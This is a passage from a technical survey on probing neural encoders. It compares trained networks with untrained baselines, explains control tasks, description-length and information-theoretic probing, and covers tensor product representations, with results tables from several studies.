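Over ten tasks, the best random encoder for each task scored an average of only 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above skip-thought, which had taken about a month to train. On film reviews, the echo state network scored 78.1 per cent, InferSent 79.7, skip-thought 79.4 and a plain average of word vectors 77.3. The comparison slightly favours the random encoders, because Wieting and Kiela chose the best of three for each task and skip-thought used older word vectors.

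Most of the performance came from the word vectors. When Wieting and Kiela replaced these with random ones too, average scores fell by 5.4 points, about three times the gain from training the encoder. The trained encoders had a clearer advantage on auxiliary tasks that depend on word order. Skip-thought detected swapped words in 69.4 per cent of sentences, compared with 62.9 per cent for the echo state network.

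Size alone also helps. The average of 300-component word vectors scored 87.5 per cent on word content, while the simplest random encoder, which also ignores word order, scored 97.1. Wieting and Kiela cite Thomas Cover's 1965 result that classes become easier to separate with a weighted sum when a non-linear mapping spreads the points over more dimensions. A trained encoder with 4,096 components therefore needs a baseline of the same size, since its advantage over a 300-component average may come only from the extra components.

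### Language modelling against three other objectives

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs trained on language modelling, English-German translation, skip-thought and autoencoding, and used untrained networks to interpret the results. Each objective was trained on the same kind of text and the same number of sentences. The language model consisted of two networks, one predicting the next word and the other reading backwards and predicting the previous word. Each encoder represented each time step with 1,000 components.

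An MLP probe predicted each word's label from the network's state at that word. One task used 45 part-of-speech tags. The other used 1,327 supertags, which describe how a word combines with its surroundings. In "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "running" shows that it takes a subject on its left and an object on its right. The supertags of all the words in a sentence nearly determine its parse. As a baseline, Zhang and Bowman gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

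The probes were trained on hand-labelled newspaper sentences, using all of the training set, 10 per cent of it, or 1 per cent (a few hundred sentences). The table gives supertagging accuracy from the better of the two recurrent layers, for encoders trained on 5 million sentences.

| Encoder | All probe data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, both directions | 92.6 | 89.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
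| Skip-thought | 88.6 | 83.7 | 75.1 |
| Autoencoder | 83.7 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Untrained | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Most frequent tag of the word | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

Language modelling gave the best results on both tasks. Even a language model trained on 1 million sentences did slightly better than a translation encoder trained on 5 million. It scored 92.5 per cent on supertags, and 96.4 per cent on parts of speech against the encoder's 96.0. Zhang and Bowman point out a possible reason that has little to do with syntax. Language models and taggers both make a prediction at every word, so a language model's states may suit this kind of test better.

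Skip-thought gained the most from additional text. When it was trained on 63 million sentences, its accuracy on supertags reached 90.3 per cent and had not yet levelled off. More text did not consistently help the autoencoder, which can copy its input without learning much about it.

With all the probe data, the untrained LSTM beat the trained autoencoder and scored only 7 points below the language model. It also scored 14 points above the most-frequent-tag baseline, so a researcher who knew only that baseline might have concluded that the untrained LSTM had learned syntax. With 1 per cent of the data, the language model lost about 10 points, while the untrained LSTM lost 23 and fell level with the baseline. On parts of speech, the untrained LSTM dropped from 93.8 per cent to 74.5, below the baseline's 81.8.

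Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that the probe memorises combinations of words. A random state after "the run" reflects both words, and with enough examples a probe can learn that this combination makes "run" a noun. It then has to learn the same thing again for "the walk" and "the climb", because nothing in the random network makes these states alike in the way that matters. A trained language model may already place them close together, so that a few examples are enough for all three. (Control tasks with random labels later gave researchers a more direct measure of how much a probe can memorise.)

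Probes were also trained to name a neighbouring word from a single LSTM state. For "I love NLP", a probe might receive the state at "NLP" and have to identify "I". The possible answers were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Untrained LSTMs did better on this task than every trained one. The trained networks therefore kept less information about the surrounding words, and their advantage in tagging came from making grammatical categories easier to read.

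The result supports the memorising explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because it shows only that the probe could have used the neighbouring words, not that it did. The drop seen with less data also supports this explanation, and it is hard to think of another that fits both findings.

Some differences between layers also appear without training. Parts of speech were generally easier to predict from the first layer than from the second in the trained translation encoders, and this was also true of the untrained LSTM, where the scores were 93.8 per cent for the first layer and 90.3 per cent for the second. In untrained networks, the first layer was also better for identifying the nearest words and the second for more distant ones. Stacking random layers is enough to spread information over a wider context, so such differences between layers are not necessarily learned.

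The untrained baseline must also receive the same words as the trained network. A left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences scored 84.9 per cent on supertags, slightly below the untrained LSTM, which read in both directions. The untrained LSTM's states therefore included information about the words that follow, which often determine how a word combines with its surroundings.

### Speech, one step at a time or pooled

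The early studies of phonemes in speech networks, by Alishahi and colleagues and by Belinkov and Glass, did not test untrained versions of their networks. In 2020, Chrupała and colleagues tested untrained versions of three speech models in *Analyzing analytical methods*. One was a recurrent network that matched spoken captions with pictures. Another had almost the same design but learned to transcribe the same captions, and got 24.4 per cent of words wrong. The third was a transformer trained on LibriSpeech, which got 2.6 per cent wrong on clean recordings.

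They ran the two linear probes described earlier on each layer of each model. One predicted the phoneme at a single time step, and the other predicted the phonemes in a pooled utterance.

They also used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that needs no trained classifier. It starts from pairs of utterances. For each pair, the researchers computed the cosine between the two pooled vectors, and separately how similar the two strings of phonemes were:

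similarity = 1 − (number of edits needed to turn one string into the other) / (length of the longer string)

"Cat" and "cap" have three phonemes each and differ in one, so their similarity is 0.67. "Cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0. The score is the correlation between these phoneme similarities and the similarities between the utterances' vectors, so it is high if utterances that sound alike have similar vectors. Like the ABX test, it depends on how strongly phonemes shape the vectors as a whole. For single time steps, the score is the correlation between the cosine of two steps' vectors and whether both steps have the same phoneme.

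In the transformer, both probes did clearly better on the trained network than on the untrained one. In the two recurrent networks, the single-step probe did nearly as well on the untrained network as on the trained one. On pooled utterances, both the probe and the similarity analysis showed a clear advantage for the trained recurrent networks, starting at the first recurrent layer. Someone who used only single-step probes would have concluded that training barely affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

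Chrupała and colleagues explain the single-step result by how the networks connect their time steps. Each state of a random recurrent layer mixes the features from the layer below with the layer's own previous state. This combines several neighbouring moments of the same sound, which makes the phoneme easier to identify, and each further layer does the same. An untrained transformer mixes each time step with all the others from the first layer on. Its random states give no extra weight to nearby sounds, and adding layers didn't improve the probe's results.

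When researchers average the states of an untrained recurrent network over an utterance, the values largely cancel, leaving an average near zero. Chrupała and colleagues say this makes the average uninformative. This is probably because the trace of any one phoneme becomes small compared with everything else in the average. Small values alone would not be a problem, since a probe can scale them up and cosine similarity ignores scale.

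An untrained network can score almost as well as a trained one even when its signal is noisier. Suppose a weighted sum of the components of a network's state is 1 while someone says /s/ and 0 during other sounds, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the untrained network and 0.1 in the trained one. At a single time step, a threshold of 0.5 correctly tells whether the sound is /s/ about 98 per cent of the time for the untrained network and nearly always for the trained one.

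Averaging over an utterance of 200 steps, of which /s/ takes up ten, shrinks the signal to 10/200, or 0.05. The noise shrinks less because neighbouring steps resemble each other. If the 200 steps count as 25 independent ones, the noise falls to a fifth of its single-step level, which is 0.05 for the untrained network and 0.02 for the trained one. With the best threshold, the probe is then right about 69 per cent of the time for the untrained network and 89 per cent for the trained one. Because the pooled test is harder, a difference in clarity that was too small to matter at a single step now affects accuracy.

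Similarity analysis on single time steps gave low correlations for all three models, and these hardly differed between trained and untrained networks. Two randomly chosen moments of speech seldom contain the same phoneme, so one of the two lists of similarities being compared is almost all zeros. Chrupała and colleagues suspect that this kept the correlations low. Pooling with learned weights gave more erratic results than simple averaging.

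Captions of similar pictures share many words, and therefore phonemes, so the picture-matching network's vectors could match phoneme similarity just by reflecting picture similarity. Chrupała and colleagues therefore measured how much the vectors helped to predict phoneme similarity after controlling for picture similarity. In the top recurrent layers, the vectors still helped substantially.

### Subtracting the untrained score

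To find out what a network has learned, researchers need to compare it with the same network before training, because raw scores alone can mislead. The English-French encoder of Conneau and colleagues, with last-state pooling, scored 81.6 per cent on top constituents and 42.4 per cent on tree depth. The untrained network scored 76.3 and 28.5 per cent on the same tasks, so training added about 5 points on top constituents and about 14 on tree depth, the task with the lower raw score.

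The largest gain was in sentence length, from 36.7 to 83.5 per cent. The last state of an untrained network mostly reflects the last few words and gives little indication of how many came before. With reconstruction as the objective, the score rose to 99.3 per cent. These results help with a question that Adi and colleagues left open. They suggest that an LSTM autoencoder encodes sentence length well mainly because of its training.

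The gain from training can depend on pooling and can be negative. Translation training raised the word content score by 12 points with last-state pooling but lowered it by 31 points with max pooling. In an untrained network, every word in the sentence has a fair chance of affecting the max-pooled vector, so a probe can easily read the words from it. Training made the words harder for this probe to read, but the vector may still encode them.

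A small gain over an untrained network doesn't prove that training did little. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the language model beat the untrained LSTM on parts of speech by under 3 points when the probe received all its data, and by almost 20 when it received 1 per cent. The networks were the same in both cases. Reports of a gain therefore need to state how much data the probe received, and preferably give results for several amounts.

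The choice of untrained baseline also matters. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) found that networks with random weights are strongly biased towards functions of a certain complexity, which depends on components such as the activation function and layer normalisation. A random LSTM is therefore not a suitable baseline for a trained transformer.

Even for a single architecture, an untrained network's score depends on how its random weights are drawn. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM averaged 81.8 over the ten practical tasks when they drew its weights from a narrow range around zero, as is common before training. The average fell to 69.4 when they used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, probably because such large weights push the gates fully open or shut. Almost any training would look successful compared with that second network. The fairest baseline is the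 same network with the weights it had just before training.

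## Does high accuracy reflect the vector or the classifier that reads it?

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so part of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from anything the encoder computed. Suppose a vector records only the word the network has just read. A probe with enough weights and examples can learn that "dog" is a noun, "eat" is a verb, and so on for the rest of the vocabulary. It will then tag most new text correctly, although the encoder only passed the word on. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task this way, as long as the vector preserves its input.

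Comparisons with an untrained encoder, such as Zhang and Bowman's, show what training adds to the vectors. Hewitt and Liang designed a test of how much a probe could memorise from the trained vectors, which those comparisons don't measure.

### Random labels for words

They used ELMo, a recurrent language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers, trained on 5.5 billion words. In the real task, the probe uses the network's state at each word to assign it one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "ran" draws the tag for adjectives, it counts as an adjective in every sentence. They drew the random tags according to their frequencies in the real task, so common tags remain about as common.

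These labels follow no rule of English, so ELMo cannot have learned them. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag, which works for any test word that also occurred in training. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results in per cent for ELMo's first LSTM layer. The MLP has one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless stated otherwise.

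| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is poor evidence of what ELMo encodes, because a probe that can memorise so many random tags could have memorised real ones too, although its low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

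Dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step, was the most popular way to limit what probes can learn, and Adi and colleagues used it. Here it made the linear probe more selective but not the MLP. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. The small MLP has about 10,700 weights, less than a quarter of the linear probe's 46,000, yet it still memorised more random tags. The number of weights is evidently not a reliable way to compare how much two kinds of probe can memorise.

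Hewitt and Liang also tested dependency edges, the links between each word and the word it depends on. In "The dog chased a cat", "dog" depends on "chased", so the probe must pick "chased" when given "dog". For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their components, reached 89.0 per cent on the real task with a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP reached 92.3 per cent but did even better on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7.

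A penalty on large weights raised the MLP's selectivity on this task to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy to 90.5 per cent. An MLP was still the most accurate probe even when Hewitt and Liang chose the settings for selectivity, so they accept that a researcher may sometimes prefer one. A bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about the tree.

Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). With an MLP probe, the second layer was more selective than an untrained LSTM reading the same word vectors (8.8 against 1.6), although accuracy alone (97.0 against 97.1 per cent) would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from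 the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what the network has learned about grammar.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by how briefly it allows someone to transmit the labels. Imagine a sender who has all the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. If there are N labels with K possible values, and the sender ignores the vectors, a uniform code takes

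N log₂ K bits

A probe can shorten the message. If the sender and receiver have the same probe, and it assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 3 bits when p is 1/8, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and almost none when p is close to 1.

The receiver doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so its cost has to count as well. Voita and Titov's "online" code handles this by sending the labels in blocks. The first block uses the uniform code. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, and train again on everything sent up to that point. The total is

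L = t log₂ K − Σ(i) log₂ p(i)

where t is the number of labels in the first block and p(i) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next one. Voita and Titov sent 0.1 per cent of the data first and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

The uniform code needs 300,000 bits for 100,000 labels with eight possible values. Two probes trained on vectors from different encoders might both reach 95 per cent accuracy, the fast one after 1 per cent of the data and the slow one only after all of it. If each probe gives its chosen answer a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other seven, a label takes 0.43 bits on average at 95 per cent accuracy and 2.85 bits at 30 per cent.

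| Labels sent | Fast probe's accuracy | Bits | Slow probe's accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | uniform code | 3,000 | uniform code | 3,000 |
| Next 9,000 | 95% | 3,800 | 30% | 25,600 |
| Next 40,000 | 95% | 17,100 | 60% | 83,800 |
| Last 50,000 | 95% | 21,300 | 85% | 51,500 |
| Total | | 45,200 | | 163,900 |

The slow probe needs more than three times as many bits. It reaches 95 per cent accuracy only when there are no labels left to send. The usual accuracy test measures only the final probes, so the two encoders would get the same score.

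Voita and Titov also tried a "variational" code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. A probe that needs many exact weights therefore has a longer code. The two codes gave similar results on ELMo, although one gets longer when the probe learns slowly and the other when the probe is complicated.

Their clearest case is ELMo's input layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. An MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.7 per cent on real parts of speech and 96.3 on random tags. The random tags are easier in one respect, because each word always has the same one, whereas the real tag of a word like "run" depends on the sentence. But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones, compared with more than 5,000 for the uniform code. Nouns tend to have similar vectors, so a probe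 can learn what they have in common from a few examples, while it has to learn random tags word by word. The real task had the shorter description length in all ten probe settings, although accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them.

Description length also separated trained ELMo from an untrained version more clearly than accuracy did. The trained version had a description length of 192 kilobits and an accuracy of 97.8 per cent, compared with 294 kilobits and 95.7 per cent for the untrained version. Description length still depends on the choice of probe, because the sender and receiver have to agree on a type of probe and a way to train it.

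### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be weak. They take the aim of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a property T and a vector R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe gives an upper limit, because its average loss per label over the whole population of sentences cannot be lower than H(T | R). The better the probe predicts, the closer this limit is to the true value. A weak probe therefore underestimates the information in the vector, and a researcher should choose the most accurate probe available, however large it is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the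 vector encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because learning the task from the vector is how one finds out what information the vector contains.

The same reasoning has a more awkward consequence. An encoder computes its vectors from the sentence S alone, and processing cannot add information about anything else, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two sentences share a vector, an ideal probe could work out which sentence produced the vector and then parse that sentence. The two sides are then equal, and the vectors contain exactly as much syntax as the sentence did, whether or not anyone has trained the encoder. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in such vectors may not be a well-founded project at all. (They set aside the limited precision of computer numbers.)

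Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Each word has only one random tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table, and selectivity favours probes that are worse at building one. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also have to memorise words when they learn a language.

The two sides interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's MLP often tagged names such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, and their linear probe did so much less. They suspect that the MLP combined two cues, one for names and one for plurals, into a category that ELMo had not formed. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the MLP was more accurate overall, so it misrepresents the vectors less often. Both points can be true, since the MLP may predict tags better and still be a worse guide to which distinctions ELMo makes.

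Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing control tasks with control functions, which remove information from the vector to measure how much is lost. They compared states from BERT, a transformer, with plain word vectors that ignore context. The uncertainty about an English word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with the plain vectors and to 0.23 with BERT, so context contributed 0.16 bits. Belinkov reports that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found control functions and control tasks almost equivalent in theory and in experiments. The disagreement is therefore more about the purpose of probing than about which control to use.

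In six of the eleven languages Pimentel and colleagues tested, BERT did no better than the plain word vectors, and usually worse. BERT's state can't have less true mutual information with the property than the word vector does, because the state also determines which word it belongs to. Their probes, the best of 50 for each case, had therefore failed to extract information that must be there in theory. They accept that this shows the need for a precise definition of how easily a probe can extract a property, and leave that definition to others.

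### Usable information

An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Conditional probing* to reply to Pimentel and colleagues. Decryption adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it makes the topic easier to extract, and an encoder can do the same for information in a sentence. Hewitt and colleagues accept Pimentel and colleagues' proof but draw the opposite conclusion from it, that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information.

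Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the missing definition. They start with a family V of permitted probes, for example all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any probe f in the family can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(T | R)

The usable information is the amount by which the vector lowers this cost, compared with the best probe in the family that ignores the vector:

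I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a suitable family of linear regressions, it is the amount of variance explained.

In the earlier example, a vector has two components whose signs may or may not match. If all four combinations of signs are equally likely, the usable information about the match is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for MLP probes. If another layer adds the product of the two components as a third component, the usable information for linear probes also rises to 1 bit. The layer has created usable information for linear probes, although the mutual information was 1 bit all along. An encoder can therefore make syntax more accessible than it was in the original sentence.

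This changes the argument about probe size, because "a linear probe can extract this property" and "an MLP can extract it" are different claims, and neither probe is correct for all purposes. Hewitt and colleagues say that a researcher should choose the family of probes for reasons outside the theory. The definition assumes the best probe in the family, however many examples it takes to find, so it would not distinguish the fast and slow probes in the worked example. Description length does account for the number of examples needed.

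Usable information does not by itself separate grammar from word identity, since an MLP can use a word's identity to predict its tag. Hewitt and colleagues deal with this by giving the plain word vector to two probes and the network's state to only one of them:

gain = score with word vector and state − score with word vector alone

The state's score then measures only what the state adds to the word, and it doesn't fall if the state has lost the word itself. They used this to settle the question about ELMo's layers. When they subtracted the word vector's score from each layer's score, the first layer provided 0.20 bits about parts of speech and the second 0.16. With the new method, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's disadvantage therefore came from words being harder to read there, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, and the first layer kept a small lead. Its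 lead on dependency labels was larger, at 1.00 bits against 0.87.

The definition is still in use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies it to comparisons between networks.

### When control scores mislead

A control task is supposed to measure the probe alone, since its labels are random and no encoder can have learned them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that this assumption fails. They replaced the classifier with a prompt. GPT-2, a transformer language model, receives 200 trained vectors followed by the sentence and the word to be tagged, and its next-token prediction serves as the tag. GPT-2's weights stay fixed.

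| Probe | Parts of speech, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Parts of speech, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompt has the lowest selectivity of the three probes because it reaches 74.48 per cent on the control task, which uses random tags. On an untrained GPT-2, though, it scored only 13.14 per cent on real tags, barely above the 12.58 per cent from always giving the most common tag. All three probes also scored lower on the control task when GPT-2 was untrained, so accuracy on that task depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the vectors, and not only on how well it can memorise.

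The result on the untrained network doesn't quite show that the prompt learns little by itself, though Li and colleagues take it as evidence of this. A prompt works through the network's own layers, and random layers may prevent it from learning anything, as they suggest. On a trained network, the prompt could still memorise a good deal.

Selectivity can also be negative for a property that the network encodes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the tree, throughout the training of two models. These properties depend on context, while the random labels depend only on the word's identity, which a classifier can easily read from the vectors. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, and that rise was informative despite the uninformative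 level.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Barez and colleagues list control tasks among the current standards for probing, along with using the least expressive probe that is sufficient, repeating the test with different random seeds and data splits, and considering description length. They advise caution and further validation if an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails.

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for parts of speech in six languages. They chose an MLP with one hidden layer of 50 units as a compromise between the two camps. Selectivity was positive at every layer of all seven models, except in Igbo, whose language family is scarce in the models' training data. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) ran control tasks for five tests of word meaning and found much lower accuracy on the random labels in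 all five.

Large probes can still succeed by memorising. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used an MLP with 1,024 hidden units and found that memorisation explained most of its apparent successes on training examples. Testing on unseen examples exposes this, but a probe that has memorised individual words can still pass if those words recur in the test, and detecting that requires a control task.

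### Control tasks for whole sentences

Control tasks are hard to transfer to sentence vectors because whole sentences rarely recur. If each sentence gets its own random label, no probe can do better than guess on new sentences, so selectivity is just the probe's accuracy above guessing on the real task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) illustrates this with transformers and recurrent Mamba models. Its control probes were trained on label sequences shuffled between inputs, and their accuracy stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline on all three tasks. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives every question in a test a fixed random answer from A to D, which has the same limitation if the probe's test questions are new. These checks can reveal experimental faults, such as test examples leaking into the training set, but they reveal little about how much a probe can memorise.

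A more useful control ties the random labels to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) ties them to position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict from a model's state at a given position whether the model can be made to answer correctly from there. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only the success rate at that position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

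The same idea would work for the sentence vectors of Conneau and colleagues. In their tree-depth task, one could assign a random depth to each sentence length, so that all 12-word sentences count as depth 9 and all 13-word sentences as depth 6. A probe could solve this only by reading the length from the vector and memorising the depth assigned to each length. High accuracy would show that the probe can turn length into arbitrary answers, so any remaining link between length and depth in the data could inflate the real score. One could do the same with the first or last word.

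A control task would not work for the main verb in their tense task, because the training and test sets share no target verbs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits the control task from its test of whether models count the letters in words for the same reason. Subtracting a control score in such cases can inflate the result. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, control probes for short word sequences scored below zero on unseen sequences, so selectivity (the real probe's score minus the control's) was higher than the real probe's score.

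Other studies use different baselines for whole texts. Aduah and Meyer consider control tasks inapplicable to classifying news articles by topic, and compare their probes with one trained on the averaged states of an untrained bidirectional LSTM. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on strings of three to five characters from the text instead of on the model's states. This measures how well the wording alone predicts the answer, which a random-label control cannot do.

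## In what form does a recurrent network store what it keeps?

Conneau and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reproduce every word of its input. Yet a probe using its max-pooled vectors picked the right word out of 1,000 for only 17.5 per cent of sentences, compared with 88.8 per cent before training. With last-state pooling, the probe was right for 23.3 per cent of sentences after training and 43.8 per cent before.

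The vectors probably contain the words, since a similar autoencoder by Shi and colleagues rebuilt its input almost perfectly. Conneau and colleagues thought the vectors store words in a form that their MLP probe could not easily decode. But the published word-content scores come from a linear probe, which they used for this task because it consistently did better than the MLP, so adding a hidden layer did not help recover the words. The MLP had at most 200 hidden units to distinguish 1,000 words, and both probes had only about 100 training sentences per word.

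### What a hidden layer adds

On the other nine tasks, Conneau and colleagues published results for both kinds of probe on the same vectors. The table shows percentage accuracy for two of their encoders with max pooling.

| Task | Translation, linear | Translation, MLP | Parse generation, linear | Parse generation, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 79.3 | 80.1 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| Tree depth | 45.7 | 51.7 | 54.6 | 63.8 |
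| Top constituents | 80.5 | 81.9 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Swapped words | 71.2 | 73.7 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| Tense | 87.8 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Subject number | 88.1 | 90.3 | 91.8 | 95.1 |
| Inverted clauses | 71.8 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 71.9 |

Most properties are nearly as easy to read with a linear probe as with a nonlinear one. Tree depth is the exception, and with last-state pooling the gap for the parse-generation encoder grows to 13 points (46.4 against 59.6 per cent). This may be because depth is the length of the longest path in the tree. If a vector stores the depths of several branches, finding the longest means taking a maximum, which a weighted sum cannot do.

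The choice of probe can therefore change the measured gap between encoders. On tree depth, the parse-generation encoder with last-state pooling leads the max-pooled translation encoder by less than 1 point with a linear probe but by 8 points with an MLP probe.

### Tying words to positions

A vector that stores a sentence has to distinguish "house boat" from "boat house". In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a general way to do this, the tensor product representation. Each word has a vector f and each position has a vector r. The network multiplies every component of f by every component of r, written f ⊗ r, and adds up the results for all the words:

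h = f(1) ⊗ r(1) + f(2) ⊗ r(2) + …

Suppose "house" is (1, 2), "boat" is (2, 1), the first position is (1, 1) and the second is (1, −1). In "house boat", the first word contributes (1, 1, 2, 2) and the second (2, −2, 1, −1), so the sentence vector is (3, −1, 3, 1). For "boat house" it is (3, 1, 3, −1). The first and third numbers are the sum of the two word vectors, as in a bag of vectors, so they do not depend on word order. The second and fourth are the first word's vector minus the second's, so they change sign when the word order is reversed.

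To recover the first word of "house boat", a probe takes half the sum of the first two numbers and half the sum of the last two, which gives (1, 2), the vector for "house". Half the difference within each pair gives (2, 1), the vector for "boat". To name the word, the probe multiplies the recovered vector by each word vector, component by component, and adds up the products. For the first word, "house" scores 5 and "boat" scores 4. Every step is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can do all of this.

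The method recovers words exactly if no position vector is a weighted sum of the others. With 300 components per word and 28 positions, the full product then has 8,400 numbers, far more than most sentence vectors have.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether trained networks store sequences this way. They trained GRU encoder-decoders with 60-component states on sequences of up to six digits. They then fitted the formula, followed by a linear map, to the encoder's vectors and gave the resulting vectors to the original decoder. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were still correct for each way of numbering the positions in the formula.

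| Task | From the left | From the right | From both ends | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the digits | 87 | 11 | 99 | 0 |
| Reverse them | 6 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Sort them | 90 | 90 | 92 | 89 |
| Alternate between left and right ends | 27 | 18 | 99 | 0 |

The network that sorted digits kept almost no information about their input order, because sorting does not require it. When McCoy and colleagues combined different types of encoder and decoder, the decoder influenced the form of storage more than the encoder did.

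They also fitted the formula to four encoders trained on real sentences. For InferSent, a recurrent encoder trained on inference, leaving out positions barely worsened the fit. The normalised error was 0.19 without positions and 0.16 to 0.18 with them. This agrees with the word content score of 87.3 per cent for Conneau and colleagues' similar inference encoder. No version of the formula fitted skip-thought vectors well.

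These results may explain the autoencoder's low score. The copying network encoded each digit's position relative to both ends of the sequence, though more strongly relative to the left, so a digit in third place left a somewhat different pattern in a sequence of five than in one of six. Sentences of 5 to 28 words have 396 different combinations of position and length. If a sentence autoencoder works the same way, 100 examples of "captain" will seldom include the same combination twice, and a probe has to learn many patterns from very few examples of each. This remains a conjecture, because none of the four sentence encoders was an autoencoder.

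### Probes without probe training

If the formula describes a network's vectors, it also determines how to read them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built probes this way. They fitted the formula to a network's final states, approximately reversed the formula's linear map, extracted the vector for one position and compared it with the vector of each token. These steps combine into a single linear probe that needs no training of its own, but fitting the formula requires data labelled with the token in each position.

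GRUs, LSTMs and plain recurrent networks, all with 256-component states, learned to copy or reverse six random tokens from a set of 20 with perfect accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the constructed probes and of ordinary trained linear probes, in per cent, averaged over the six positions. The last column gives the trained probe's accuracy at its worst position.

| Network and task | Trained | Constructed | Trained, worst position |
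|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, copying | 99.9 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Plain, reversing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GRU, copying | 98.1 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| GRU, reversing | 89.1 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| LSTM, copying | 92.8 | 90.1 | 85.1 |
| LSTM, reversing | 83.0 | 81.5 | 65.9 |

The constructed probes come close to the trained ones and mostly do badly at the same positions. This supports the idea that token contributions add up, but it is weaker evidence that a token has the same code in every position, because the formula had 64 components each for tokens and positions, enough to assign an arbitrary vector to every combination of the two. Zhang and McCoy report that the formula also worked for combinations they left out when fitting it, which is better evidence for a shared code.

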